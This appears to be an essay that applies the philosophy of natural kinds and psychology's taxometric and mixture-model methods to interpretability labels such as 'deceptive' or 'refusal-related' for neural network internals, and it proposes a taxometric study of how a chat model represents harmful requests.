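# Whether interpretability categories for model internals are natural kinds or arbitrary cuts

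## What the labels are applied to, and what would make one a natural kind

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks by finding the internal parts and steps that produce it. Researchers in the field call a part of a network monosemantic if it responds to one coherent property of the input, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. They describe internal states as deceptive, refusal-related (active when a model declines a request) or safety-relevant. People who audit AI systems would like to rely on these labels, so it matters whether the categories are natural kinds or arbitrary cuts.

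Some categories turn out to match nothing and are abandoned, as phlogiston was in chemistry and hysteria was in medicine. Others, such as the chemical elements, match groupings that existed before anyone named them, and philosophers call these natural kinds. A label in interpretability might mark a natural kind, part of a continuum, or a grouping that people made for their own purposes, and the answer may well vary from label to label.

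### The parts that get labels

A language model processes text in small pieces through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each position in the text, often thousands of entries long. This list, called an activation, is a vector, or an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry. A neuron corresponds to a single entry. A direction is any line through the space, and it usually mixes many neurons. The dot product *x·d* measures how far an activation *x* points along a direction *d* of length one.

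Early work on image classifiers suggested that single neurons stood for single attributes, such as "red" or "vertical edge". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recounts how researchers then found neurons that fire for unrelated properties, and began to suspect that networks store properties "in superposition", along directions that are almost but not exactly at right angles. This would let a layer represent more properties than it has neurons.

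In two dimensions, for example, only two directions can be perpendicular, but three can sit at 120 degrees to one another. Let each of the three stand for a different property. If only one property is present, the activation lies along that property's direction, and its dot product is 1 with that direction and −0.5 with each of the others. Replacing negative numbers with zero, as many networks do at some point in each layer, leaves 1 for the property that is present and 0 for the others. If two properties are present, the dot product for each is 0.5 instead of 1. So the arrangement works well only for properties that rarely occur together.

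To pull such mixtures apart, researchers train a second, much simpler network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on a large collection of activations. Its encoder computes a strength for each entry in a long list:

*z* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions, each of length one:

*x̂* = *c* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₙ*d*ₙ.

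Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *c* and the directions to minimize ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + … + *z*ₙ). The squared term measures the reconstruction error. The second term penalizes total strength and pushes most strengths to exactly zero on any given input, which is why the name includes "sparse". Each entry in the list, with its direction and strength, is a latent. The researcher chooses the length of the list and λ, and some designs replace the penalty with a cap on how many latents may be active at once.

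Latents have no names until they are labelled. In automatic labelling, a program collects the passages that activate a latent most strongly, and a language model writes a short description based on them. The description therefore tends to fit the latent's strongest activations and may fit weaker ones poorly. A common check is to have a model predict, from the description alone, where the latent will activate on new text.

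To build a probe, a researcher chooses a property, such as whether a statement is true, gathers labelled examples, and trains a simple classifier to read the property from activations. A linear probe computes *w·x* + *b* from the activation *x* and outputs "yes" above a threshold. Because it does this even when the underlying quantity varies smoothly, its two-valued output is not evidence of two classes. A probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the rest of the network uses it. Steering tests for use by adding a multiple α of some direction *v* to the activation, running the rest of the network from *x* + α*v*, and observing how the output changes.

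"Unit" here means anything in this inventory that gets a label, whether a neuron, a direction or a latent. Researchers usually say "feature", but they use it in several senses. Williams and colleagues separate two of them with a distinction from the philosophy of mind between a representation's vehicle, the internal item that does the representing, and its content, the thing it represents. "Feature" can mean either a direction in activation space or what the direction represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use it for the variables of the network's computation, which researchers must posit and discover as physicists did subatomic particles. In some mathematical work on superposition, features are the inputs the experimenter supplies. It is clearer to use "unit" for the vehicle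 and "feature" for the property it represents. The distinction matters for natural kinds because deception could be a legitimate type of behaviour even if no single unit corresponds to it.

### What philosophers require of a natural kind

Neural networks are artefacts, but artefacts can form natural kinds if "natural" means "not arbitrary". Khalidi's *Natural Kinds* (2023) points out that "natural" has several opposites, including "artificial" and "social", and that philosophers need the contrast with "arbitrary". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) is slightly more cautious. It counts synthetic vitamin C as belonging to a natural kind, but treats it as debatable whether a compound can be a natural kind if every instance is synthetic.

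Khalidi takes projectibility to be the most widely accepted requirement for a natural kind. A category is projectible if knowing that something belongs to it lets us infer something further. Knowing that a sample is beryllium lets us infer that it melts at 1560 K, whereas knowing that it has a mass of one kilogram lets us infer nothing of interest. For networks, this means a label should help researchers predict things that weren't used to assign it. If they call a latent refusal-related because it fires on prompts that the model refuses, the label adds no information unless it also helps them predict something else, such as what the model will do when they switch the latent off.

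Philosophers disagree about what makes a category projectible. Essentialists answer that its members share an essence. Putnam (1973) imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the rain and oceans consist of a liquid indistinguishable from water at normal temperatures and pressures but with a long and complicated chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. Visitors from Earth would at first take it for water, then correct themselves once they learned the chemistry. On this view, a liquid is water because it is H₂O, whatever it looks like. Saul Kripke similarly argued that gold necessarily has atomic number 79. Philosophers often speak of a single Kripke-Putnam view, but according to *Externalism without Essentialism*, Putnam later distanced himself from Kripke's essentialism. Essentialists generally require an essence to consist of properties that all and only the members have, and have necessarily. Many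 also require these properties to be intrinsic and microscopic.

Electrons meet the standard because they have fixed mass, charge and spin, but lemons, which Putnam also used as an example, do not. In *Disorder*, the philosopher of biology Dupré (2025) describes the Meyer lemon, a cross between a citron and a hybrid of mandarin and pomelo. Everyone calls its fruit lemons, though not all lemons share a genetic make-up. Units in a network look more like lemons than electrons in this respect. What a direction does depends on which weights write to it and read from it, so its role is entirely relational, and an intrinsic essence is the wrong thing to look for.

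The most influential alternative comes from Boyd (1991), who argued in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* that a kind can be a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. A member may lack a few of these properties. Boyd's model case is the biological species, whose members resemble one another imperfectly and whose interbreeding helps to maintain the resemblance. *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, by de Canson, gives the example of multiple sclerosis, in which immune cells destroy the sheath around nerve fibres. That one process explains why patients lose vision, lesions show up on scans, drugs that dampen the immune system often help, and disability tends to increase. A doctor who knows the diagnosis can expect the rest of the cluster, though not every patient has all of it.

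Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, thinks the mechanism matters less than it seems. If two clusters belong to one kind when the same kind of mechanism sustains them, we still need to say when two mechanisms are of the same kind, which raises the original question again. Slater takes this regress from the philosopher Carl Craver. Nor does having a mechanism guarantee stability, since a thermostat with faulty wiring is still a thermostat but doesn't keep the room warm. Slater proposes to drop the mechanism requirement and keep what it was supposed to ensure, which is that some of the properties reliably indicate the others. His example is a clique of five friends. If Peg, Quinn and Ralph are at the mall, then Sarah and Tim are probably there too, however long they all stay.

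Slater distinguishes this "cliquish" stability from the stability of an individual that keeps its properties over time. Cliquish stability suits neural networks better. We can ask whether the rest of a pattern reliably appears when part of it does, but it makes little sense to ask whether an activation persists, since it belongs to one position in one run of the model.

Khalidi agrees with Slater that a kind needs no shared underlying mechanism, but he thinks its properties must cause one another in a recurring pattern. Electrons have no inner mechanism, and the categories male and female rest on chromosomes in humans and on temperature in many reptiles, yet biologists use these categories fruitfully across species. Clustering alone might be enough for prediction, but explaining something requires knowing what causes what. Khalidi accepts that this view yields a great many kinds, because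 the world contains so many causal patterns, but he denies that their number makes any of them less real.

Khalidi would identify natural kinds by looking to the categories of the sciences, which he treats as a good but fallible guide. This is sound advice for chemistry, but it helps less with interpretability because the science is so young. Williams and colleagues note that people in the field often call it "pre-paradigmatic". Its vocabulary has not been through the long process of revision that removed phlogiston from chemistry, so a label's usefulness to researchers is weak evidence that it marks a kind, and each label has to be tested separately for projectibility.

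Dupré doubts that there is a single best classification. Carpenters count several rot-resistant woods as cedar, among them the true cedars of the genus *Cedrus*, a juniper and a cypress, while botanists separate them. Dupré argues that both are right, since the woods share the properties that matter to carpenters, and the category predicts how well a chest or a fence will last. Scientists also disagree among themselves, and biologists have more than two dozen definitions of "species" in circulation. Dupré calls his position promiscuous realism, the view that there are many overlapping classifications, each relative to a purpose, and that all of them are real.

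Conventionalists, at the far end of the range, hold that classifications reflect human interests and not divisions in nature. Hardly anyone would dispute this for some categories. Boyd's example is the fish fork, whose definition is largely up to us, whereas the definition of a gene is not. Legal marriage in New York State falls in between, since it involves both consent, which is a matter of psychology, and a properly ordained member of the clergy, which is a matter of rules. But a conventional category can still support inferences. Khalidi (2024) observes in a later encyclopedia entry, *Natural Kinds*, that married and unmarried men in many societies differ in life expectancy, political views and rates of imprisonment. Marriage is therefore conventional but not arbitrary, unlike "round and green things", a category that covers some apples and some tennis balls and supports no further inference.

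### Sharp edges and real categories

John Locke thought that genuine species would have gaps between them. He observed only smooth gradations, so he concluded that the species people name are conventional. Some modern essentialists also require gaps between natural kinds, as part of their definition of the term. Chlorine and argon meet this requirement because chlorine atoms have 17 protons, argon atoms have 18, and no atom falls in between. If these essentialists are right, finding that a property of a network varies continuously would be enough to show that any category based on it is conventional.

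The inference is bad because it treats two questions as one. A category's boundary is sharp if there are no cases in between, but how natural the category is depends on what it lets people predict and explain, so a category can have either property, both, or neither.

- Chemical elements are sharp and natural.
- Temperature is graded and natural. Bodies can have any temperature across an enormous range, and few quantities in physics explain more.
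- Legal adulthood is sharp and conventional. In many countries a person becomes an adult at midnight on an eighteenth birthday, with no halfway status, although nothing in the body changes that night. Legislators could have picked another age, and some have.
- A random range of shoe sizes, say 41 to 43, is neither. One can state the limits exactly, but feet just outside the range are hardly different from feet just inside it, and no law or custom treats their owners differently.

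A continuous quantity may be a natural kind even if a particular cut along it is arbitrary. Khalidi argues that mass could be a kind, because everything with mass shares further properties such as exerting gravitational pull, while "having a mass of one kilogram" is not one. The same goes for a temperature of 0 °C, since objects at that temperature need have nothing else in common. But water freezes at 0 °C at ordinary pressure, so a cut can matter for one system and not for others. In a network, the corresponding cut would be a strength at which later layers start to behave differently, which an experimenter can look for.

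A natural kind can also have blurred edges for another reason. New species arise through populations that belong fully to neither the old species nor the new one, so Boyd argues that a classification that left these populations out would hide the process biologists want to explain. Similarly, "deceptive" could still be a useful category if deceptive and honest behaviour shade into one another. But anyone who needs a threshold would have to defend it by pointing to a change in behaviour at that level or to how harmful different mistakes would be.

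### Three questions about discreteness

Someone who asks whether the features of a network are discrete may have any of these questions in mind:

- Is there one determinate list of units?
- Is a given unit either on or off, or is it active by degrees?
- Do units, inputs or behaviours fall into types?

Whether there is one correct list of a network's features is a separate question from whether each feature is all-or-nothing, though an answer to one is often taken as an answer to the other. A list can be determinate while everything on it comes in degrees. There is one list of chemical elements, but a rock can contain almost any proportion of each. Similarly, a network might have a unique set of directions, each with a strength that varies smoothly from input to input. It is also possible for every item to be strictly on or off without there being a unique list. Given two yes-or-no facts,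 A and B, one can replace B with "A and B agree" and lose no information, so there are at least two equally complete lists.

To test whether a list of latents is natural, researchers can compare rival decompositions, for instance by training SAEs of different sizes or from different random starts and checking how far they arrive at the same latents. Such experiments may not settle the question, as an invented example shows. Suppose a network represents each picture as the sum of a colour vector (red or blue) and a shape vector (round or square), with all four vectors of length one and at right angles to each other. An SAE could list the four attributes and use two latents per picture, each at strength 1. It could also list the four combinations, such as red-and-round, and use one latent per picture at strength √2. Both lists reconstruct every activation perfectly. Training penalises the total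 strength per picture, which is 2 for the attributes and about 1.41 for the combinations, so it favours the combinations. A researcher who wanted the shortest list would prefer the attributes once there were more colours and shapes, since ten of each make 20 attributes but 100 combinations.

Neither preference is a fact about the network. Williams and colleagues make roughly this point when they say that decomposition is not a purely empirical task. They object to the hope of "carving neural networks at their joints", a phrase they quote from a survey of open problems, because it assumes that a complex system has one correct set of parts regardless of what we want to explain. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without supposing that only one of these levels is real. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal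 understanding, and would expect the best one to depend on the goal.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the opposite side. They argue that as a network learns to generalise, it forms internal structure that amounts to an explanation of its own behaviour, and that the researcher's job is to extract it. Their standard, explanatory faithfulness, requires an explanation to match the model's activations layer by layer as well as its outputs. The attributes and the combinations match the activations equally well, so this standard does not favour either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that the underlying explanation is unique, and they tie good explanation to compression, which would seem to favour the shorter list of attributes. But the choice then depends on the preference for compression, and Williams and colleagues could reply that this is just the sort of assumption they had in mind.

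Experiments can still rule out some options, so the disagreement is narrower than it sounds. If later layers respond to colour in the same way whatever the shape, then steering along "red" will have one consistent effect, and the attributes will give the simpler causal account. Dupré would presumably call both lists real and ask what each is for, without accepting every possible list.

Telling whether a unit is either on or off, or active by degrees, requires measuring its activation strength across many inputs. Two separate humps in the distribution would suggest two states, and one continuous spread would suggest degrees. However, an SAE latent is exactly zero on most inputs because its encoder sets negative values to zero and its training rewards sparsity, so the gap between "silent" and "active" is partly a result of its design. The choice of inputs can also create a gap. If an experimenter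 tests a refusal-related direction only on blatantly harmful and perfectly innocent requests, two humps may appear just because the test left out borderline requests.

For labels that name types, the cases are all the members of the broader class that the types are supposed to divide. Testing whether monosemantic and polysemantic units form two groups requires a broad sample of units, and testing whether harmful requests form a distinct class requires a broad sample of requests. Testing whether deception is a distinct type of behaviour requires a sample of behaviours that includes half-truths and honest mistakes. Psychologists have long faced the same problem with diagnoses, and have built statistical tests to distinguish a taxon, a class whose members differ in kind from everyone else, from a dimension, a quantity on which people differ only in degree.

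## Taxometric tests: how to tell a class from a range of degrees

Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist, suspected that vulnerability to schizophrenia is something a person either has or lacks. Nobody can observe the vulnerability directly, so he needed a way to infer from ordinary test scores whether vulnerable people form a distinct class. In the 1960s, he and his colleagues began to develop methods for this, called taxometrics. Researchers then used taxometrics to study depression, dementia and personality (Ruscio and Wang, 2022, *Taxometric Analysis*).

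Psychiatric manuals divide people into those who have a disorder and those who don't, and a committee can draw such a line anywhere. Meehl (1995), in *Bootstraps taxometrics*, insisted that whether the line matches a real class is an empirical question and "not a matter of convention or preference". The answer also gives a clue about causes, since many small influences that add up tend to produce a dimension, while a class usually needs something more abrupt, such as one decisive cause or a threshold that several causes together push a person over.

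### Why a histogram is not enough

The obvious test, plotting everyone's scores and looking for two humps, can miss a class. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped scores with the same standard deviation. Their combined histogram has two humps only if the group means are more than two standard deviations apart. At a gap of 1.5 standard deviations, which most psychologists would consider very large, the histogram has a single broad hump.

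Two humps can also appear where there is no class. If all the questions in an exam are about equally hard, students slightly below that level get most of them wrong and students slightly above it get most of them right. Marks then pile up at both ends even if ability varies smoothly. A probe that reports a probability can produce the same effect, because converting its raw output to a probability squeezes high values towards 1 and low values towards 0.

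Meehl's solution was to study how several measurements relate to one another. Each measurement is an indicator, an observable variable that researchers use to infer an unobservable class or dimension. A class affects the relations between indicators even when each indicator's distribution has only one hump.

### Four procedures

The first procedure, MAMBAC ("mean above minus below a cut"), needs two indicators. Suppose a researcher has recorded the height and voice depth of many adults, but not their sex. She sorts them by height, the input indicator, and cuts the list at a series of points. At each cut she takes the average voice depth of the people above it, subtracts the average of those below it, and plots the difference.

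If there are two classes, the curve peaks near the cut that separates them best. For example, if the input perfectly sorts two equally large classes whose average outputs differ by 2, a cut at the boundary gives a difference of 2. A cut that leaves only the top tenth above it gives 1.11, because many members of the higher class fall below it. If there is a dimension instead, the curve is lowest in the middle and rises toward both ends, because a cut near an end isolates extreme cases. If input and output are normally distributed and correlate at 0.6, the difference is 0.96 standard deviations for a cut at the middle of the list and 1.17 for a cut at the top tenth.

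MAXCOV ("maximum covariance") needs three indicators. The researcher again sorts the cases by one of them, divides the list into successive groups, called windows, and computes the covariance of the other two indicators within each window. Ruscio (2015), in *Taxometrics*, illustrates this by sorting people by height and using voice pitch and sensitivity to nonverbal cues as the other two indicators. Women on average have higher voices and are more sensitive to these cues. Nearly all the shortest people are women and nearly all the tallest are men, so voice pitch and sensitivity barely covary within those windows. The covariance peaks in the middle windows, which mix men and women, because anyone there with a high voice is probably a woman and so probably more sensitive too.

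The size of the peak follows from a short calculation. Let *p* be the share of taxon members in a window, and let *D*₁ and *D*₂ be the gaps between the two classes' averages on the two outputs. The window's average on the first output is *pD*₁ above the average of the non-members. Taxon members therefore exceed the window's average by (1 − *p*)*D*₁, and non-members fall short of it by *pD*₁. The same holds for the second output. If the outputs are uncorrelated within each class, the average product of the two deviations is (1 − *p*)²*D*₁*D*₂ for members and *p*²*D*₁*D*₂ for non-members. Weighting these by the size of each class gives

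covariance = *p*(1 − *p*)²*D*₁*D*₂ + (1 − *p*)*p*²*D*₁*D*₂ = *p*(1 − *p*)*D*₁*D*₂.

If both gaps are 2, the covariance is 1.0 in a window where 50% of the cases belong to the taxon, 0.36 where 10% do, and about 0.08 where 2% do.

A dimension should produce a flat line instead. Suppose three normally distributed indicators, each with variance 1, correlate at 0.8 with a single underlying quantity and are otherwise unrelated. Holding the input indicator fixed removes 64 per cent of the variance in the underlying quantity and leaves 36 per cent. The covariance of the two output indicators is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.36, or about 0.23. Under a normal distribution the remaining variance is the same at every level of the input, so the covariance is about 0.23 in every narrow window. Because a dimension also gives a covariance well above zero, the evidence for a class is a peak in the curve.

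MAXEIG ("maximum eigenvalue") extends the idea to any number of outputs. The windows usually overlap by 90 per cent. For each window, the researcher puts the covariances between the outputs in a square table, replaces the variances on its diagonal with zeros, and computes the table's largest eigenvalue, which summarises how strongly the outputs vary together. With two outputs, this is the size of their covariance. If there are three outputs, each with a gap of 2, it reaches 2.0 in an evenly mixed window. The curves look like those of MAXCOV, and Ruscio and his colleagues found the results so similar that agreement between the two procedures hardly counts as independent confirmation.

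L-Mode ("latent mode") uses factor analysis instead of cuts or windows. The researcher finds the weighted combination of indicators that best captures what they share, then plots the distribution of everyone's scores on it. Two humps suggest a taxon and one hump a dimension. This works better than a histogram of a single indicator because combining indicators averages out their noise. Four indicators with gaps of 1.25 standard deviations would each show one hump, but if they are uncorrelated within the classes, the gap on their average is 2.5 standard deviations and two humps appear. The exam effect can still produce two humps without a class if it affects every indicator.

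### Simulated comparison data

Early users of these methods compared their curves by eye with textbook examples, most of which came from normally distributed data. But real scores are often skewed. When most people score low on a symptom scale and a few score very high, the covariance may climb steadily towards the high end even if the symptom is a dimension. A rare taxon produces much the same curve, because its members fall mostly in the last few windows. Researchers who expected a class could therefore easily mistake a skewed dimension for one.

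John Ruscio and colleagues addressed this in 2007 by simulating the results that classes and dimensions would each produce with similar data. Their method creates two large artificial populations, one with two classes and one with only dimensions, that both reproduce the real data's distributions and correlations. It then draws many samples of the same size as the real one, typically a hundred from each population, and runs the same procedure on each sample to get an average curve for each structure.

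FitCat is the root-mean-square distance between the real curve and the average curve from the two-class population, and FitDim is the same distance for the dimensional population. The comparison curve fit index combines them:

CCFI = FitDim / (FitDim + FitCat).

If the real curve is 0.09 from the dimensional curve and 0.03 from the categorical one, the CCFI is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.03), or 0.75. Values near 1 favour a class, values near 0 favour a dimension, and 0.5 means the two fit equally well or equally badly. Researchers average the index over several procedures and treat values from 0.45 to 0.55, or more cautiously from 0.40 to 0.60, as ambiguous. Even clear cases seldom reach the ends of the scale. When Stamovlasis, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2018), in *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis*, ran the procedures on artificial data of known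 structure, the dimensional data scored 0.27 and the categorical data 0.90.

To build the two-class population, the program needs the base rate, which is the proportion of the population that belongs to the class. Researchers used to supply one estimate. They can now repeat the analysis for every base rate from 2.5 to 97.5 per cent in steps of 2.5 and look for a peak in the CCFI. If there is a class, the base rate at the peak is roughly its size. Kliem, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms in four representative surveys*, did this for 36,630 German ninth-graders. With the nine American diagnostic criteria as indicators, the average CCFI was 0.31, and it stayed below 0.5 at every base rate. They concluded that clinicians would have to set the diagnostic threshold by an outside criterion, such as truancy.

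The tests are only as good as the data. Ruscio and Wang recommend the following minimum conditions:

- at least 300 cases, of which at least 50, and at least a tenth of the total, belong to the supposed taxon;
- at least two indicators, or three for every procedure except MAMBAC, each with four or more ordered values;
- a gap of at least 1.25 standard deviations between the groups on each indicator;
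- correlations of no more than 0.30 between indicators within each group.

The last condition matters because the MAXCOV calculation assumes no correlation within the classes. Any such correlation adds to the covariance in every window. If it is equally strong in both classes, it raises the whole curve, which does little harm, but if it is stronger in one class, it tilts the curve and can hide or shift the peak.

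### The record in psychology

Taxometrics began as a search for classes, but psychologists using it have mostly found dimensions. Haslam, McGrath and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensions over categories*, collected 317 CCFI findings from 183 articles. Of these, 240 favoured a dimension, 53 favoured a taxon and 24 were ambiguous. The estimated average CCFI was 0.40. Mental disorders were no more likely to be taxa than ordinary personality traits, and none of the 17 research areas favoured taxa overall.

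Older studies found taxa more often. Of 185 findings made without the CCFI, 58 per cent were taxonic, compared with 17 per cent of those made with it. The contrast is clearest for schizotypy, the class that Meehl set out to find. Researchers reported a taxon in 29 of 33 analyses without the CCFI and in one of 11 with it. Since simulations show no significant bias in the CCFI towards either result, Haslam and colleagues attribute the difference to bias in the older methods.

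Taxometric studies have identified six psychological characteristics that may be taxa: alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder, problem gambling, autism, suicide risk and paedophilia. Most of these findings have been replicated only once. Biological sex also qualified, which gives some support to the method.

Researchers disagree most about autism. James, Dubey and colleagues (2016), in *The Latent Structure of Autistic Traits*, gave a questionnaire to 1,139 adults and obtained CCFIs between 0.67 and 0.86, although the distribution of total scores had a single peak. The procedures all indicated a class, but estimates of its size ranged from about 15 per cent of the sample with most procedures to 36 per cent with MAMBAC. Frazier, Chetcuti and colleagues (2023), in *Categorical versus dimensional structure of autism spectrum disorder*, used eye-tracking, clinicians' observations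 and parents' reports. Nine of their ten sets of indicators favoured a class.

In Deserno, Bathelt and colleagues' *Probing the overarching continuum theory* (2022), whether the test indicated a class or a range of degrees depended on who was in the sample. Comparing autistic children with typically developing ones gave a CCFI of 0.76. Adding children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) lowered it to 0.36. The ADHD group's average scores on the questionnaire of social difficulties lay about halfway between those of the other two groups, so these children probably filled in what had looked like a gap.

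In *Categories or dimensions?*, Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026) think that much of the evidence for an autism taxon comes from the way researchers recruit. Diagnosed autism is uncommon, so researchers often recruit patients separately and merge them with a general sample. Toffalini and colleagues simulated this with a purely dimensional trait. The top 1 per cent of an artificial population received a diagnosis, and the sample consisted of 1,000 people drawn at random from the population and 1,000 drawn from the diagnosed. Over a thousand repetitions, the median CCFI was 0.88 and the lowest was 0.80, which researchers would read as strong evidence for a class. A single random sample of 2,000 from the same population gave 0.47.

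The published studies show the same pattern. Across 14 articles on autism, ADHD and language disorders, 20 of the 31 analyses with clear or suspected merging reported a taxon, compared with 8 of the 54 without merging. Frazier and colleagues argued that their sample avoided this problem because it included children with other developmental conditions as well as children with none. That should help, but autistic children still made up 45 to 80 per cent of most of their datasets, far more than in any population. Autism may still be a taxon, but most of the studies that support this could have found the same results even if it were not.

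### Objections and replies

Some critics think the choice between a class and a dimension is too narrow. A condition might involve three classes, a class whose members also vary in severity, or symptoms that cause one another without a shared underlying cause. Taxometrics allows for variation within each of its two classes, but it cannot detect more than two classes and has no model of symptoms that cause one another. A low CCFI is therefore evidence against two classes, but it does not prove that there is a single smooth dimension. Researchers can consider a wider range of structures by comparing the likelihood of several explicit models.

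Others suspect that the tests miss rare classes. If few cases belong to the taxon, there may be no window in which they make up half. Haslam and colleagues checked this by comparing studies of the general population with studies of patients, among whom disorders are far more common. The average CCFI was 0.41 in the first group and 0.40 in the second, so rarity doesn't seem to explain why dimensional results are more common.

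The method should be used with indicators that separate the groups widely but hardly correlate within them. Toffalini and colleagues point out that this may be practically impossible if the underlying structure is a dimension, because indicators that track the dimension closely enough to separate high from low will also correlate among people on the same side of the line. Their simulated dimension scored an inconclusive 0.47, and they suspect this was why. Kliem and colleagues suggest that researchers can treat persistent correlation within the groups as a sign of a dimension. This seems fair, provided that the indicators don't overlap for some trivial reason, such as two questions being nearly identical.

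The procedures also sometimes disagree. Stamovlasis and colleagues tested whether children's ideas about physical phenomena fall into distinct types. In one study, they obtained 0.57 from MAMBAC, 0.44 from MAXEIG and 0.62 from L-Mode. The average was 0.54, and they rightly called the result ambiguous.

### A design for model internals

Taxometric methods don't require the cases to be people. Psychologists have already applied them to vivid memories and to marriages. Researchers could also apply them to the units of a network, using monosemanticity scores as indicators, or to the network's responses to different inputs. The second use could test whether a chat model treats harmful requests as a distinct class or represents harmfulness by degrees.

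Each request would be one case. The cases should all come from one source, such as a random sample of what users actually ask. Researchers often train probes on a standard set of harmful requests combined with an equally large set of innocent ones, but that design gave 0.88 for a pure dimension. If harmful requests are too rare in the sample, the researcher can restrict it to topics where they are more common, such as medicines or computer security, and include every request on those topics, even borderline ones. She should also remove near-copies, because hundreds of requests built on one template would form a clump of their own. Sample size is not a problem, because a model can process 20,000 requests more easily than a clinic can interview 300 patients.

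The indicators need to be graded and to come from different parts of the process. Three candidates are:

- the dot product of the activation at a middle layer with a direction associated with harmfulness;
- the log-odds that the model's reply begins with a refusal;
- the amount of steering needed to turn a refusal into an answer, or an answer into a refusal.

Log-odds are better than probabilities here because they are not squeezed towards 0 and 1. The strength of a single SAE latent would be a poor choice because its many zeros make it extremely skewed. Dot products from two neighbouring layers would also be a poor choice because each layer passes on most of what it receives, so the two numbers would correlate strongly within any class.

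A researcher who finds the direction by training a probe to separate "harmful" from "harmless" may build the division into the indicator. Frazier and colleagues combined eye-tracking measurements from seven tasks in two ways. The CCFI was 0.63 when they combined them to predict the yes-or-no diagnosis, and 0.52 when they combined them to predict a graded score for autistic traits. The second set also separated the groups less well, which may explain some of the difference, and with another grouping of the measurements the two approaches gave almost the same result. It would still be wise to train a second probe on graded ratings of harm and see whether the answer holds.

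Simulated comparison data would work as they do in psychology, but the researcher should add real controls. Seals (2002) tested MAXCOV on handedness, a known class, and worry, a known dimension, before using it to study borderline personality disorder. MAXCOV classified both controls correctly. For a language model, the known class could be whether a request is in English or French, and the known dimension could be the request's length, with indicators for both read from the same layers. If the procedure fails to distinguish these two controls, its result for harmfulness is weak evidence.

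In a second analysis, people would rate the text of the requests alone for how much damage an answer could do, how likely misuse is, and how openly the writer states a bad intention. If these ratings form a dimension while the internal indicators form a taxon, then the boundary comes from the model and not from the requests. Training might well produce such a boundary, since it rewards the model for either answering or declining. Meehl similarly thought that some taxa in people arise from a shared environment and not from a specific biological cause, and Haslam and colleagues speculate that addictions may be of this type. A boundary created by training would still be sharp, and it might predict what the model does next. But it could lie in a different place in another model, or in the same model after further training, so an auditor would have to test for it again each time.

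## Comparing mixture models with dimensional models

Because taxometric curves cannot detect more than two classes, researchers compare a wider range of structures by writing each one as a probability model, fitting all the models to the same data, and seeing which predicts the data best. Stamovlasis and colleagues recommend doing this in addition to taxometrics. Fitting only a class model assumes from the start that there are classes, and factor analysis, as James and colleagues point out, likewise assumes dimensions.

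### Models with classes, degrees or both

In a latent class model, every case belongs to one of several unobserved classes. ("Latent" here just means unobserved, and has nothing to do with the latents of an SAE.) Each class has its own probabilities for the indicators. Within a class the indicators are unrelated, which statisticians call local independence, so class membership accounts for every correlation between them. If π₁, π₂ and so on are the shares of the classes, the probability of a set of answers *y* is

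P(*y*) = Σ over classes *c* of π*c* × P(*y*₁ | *c*) × P(*y*₂ | *c*) × P(*y*₃ | *c*) × …

Suppose 40 per cent of children understand why the earth is round and answer each of three questions correctly with probability 0.9, while the others do so with probability 0.2. By Bayes' theorem, a child with three right answers has a 0.98 probability of being in the class that understands, but a child with two right answers and one wrong has a probability of only 0.63. Some children's classification is uncertain even though every child belongs to one of two distinct classes, so uncertain classification is not evidence of a continuum.

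A latent profile model does the same for continuous indicators. Each class has an average on each indicator, and its members scatter around that average, usually with a normal distribution.

The factor model replaces the class with a quantity *F*, on which cases can have any value:

*x*ⱼ = *a*ⱼ + λⱼ*F* + *e*ⱼ.

The loading λⱼ is how much indicator *j* rises when *F* rises by one standard deviation, and *e*ⱼ is noise. Local independence holds here too, because the indicators are unrelated among cases with the same *F*.

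A factor mixture model allows members of the same class to differ by degree. Each class has its own averages and loadings, so autism, for example, could be a class whose members vary in severity. The model reduces to the factor model when there is only one class, and to the latent profile model when all loadings are zero.

### Scoring the models

The likelihood of a model is the probability, or for continuous data the probability density, that it assigns to the data. Researchers usually report its logarithm. A model with more parameters nearly always has a higher likelihood on the data used to fit it, because it can reproduce the simpler model and then adapt to accidents of the sample. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) corrects for this:

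BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*,

where *k* is the number of parameters, *n* the number of cases and *L* the likelihood. Lower values are better. With 1,000 cases, each extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by about 3.5 to be worth adding.

Another solution is to fit the models to part of the data and compute the likelihood of the rest. For a language model, the researcher should hold out whole documents, because neighbouring positions in a document share much of their content.

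Such criteria can disagree badly. James and colleagues used eight of them to decide how many factors lay behind their 50-question autism questionnaire, and the answers ranged from one to twelve. BIC indicated eight factors, and a version of BIC adjusted for sample size indicated eleven. A more serious problem is that any criterion ranks only the models that researchers have fitted.

### Why correlations cannot decide

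The MAXCOV calculation also works for a whole sample. If a class has a share *q* of all cases and gaps of *d*₁ and *d*₂ on two indicators that are unrelated within each group, their covariance is

*q*(1 − *q*)*d*₁*d*₂.

In the factor model, the covariance is λ₁λ₂. The two models therefore give identical covariances whenever

λ = *d*√(*q*(1 − *q*)).

If a class contains 20 per cent of the cases and there is a gap of 2 between the classes on every indicator, the covariance between any two indicators is 0.2 × 0.8 × 2 × 2 = 0.64. A one-factor model with loadings of 2 × √0.16 = 0.8 gives the same covariance, because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the noise has a variance of 0.36, every indicator has a total variance of 1 in both models. The match holds for any number of indicators. More generally, a model with k classes has the same covariances as some model with k − 1 factors.

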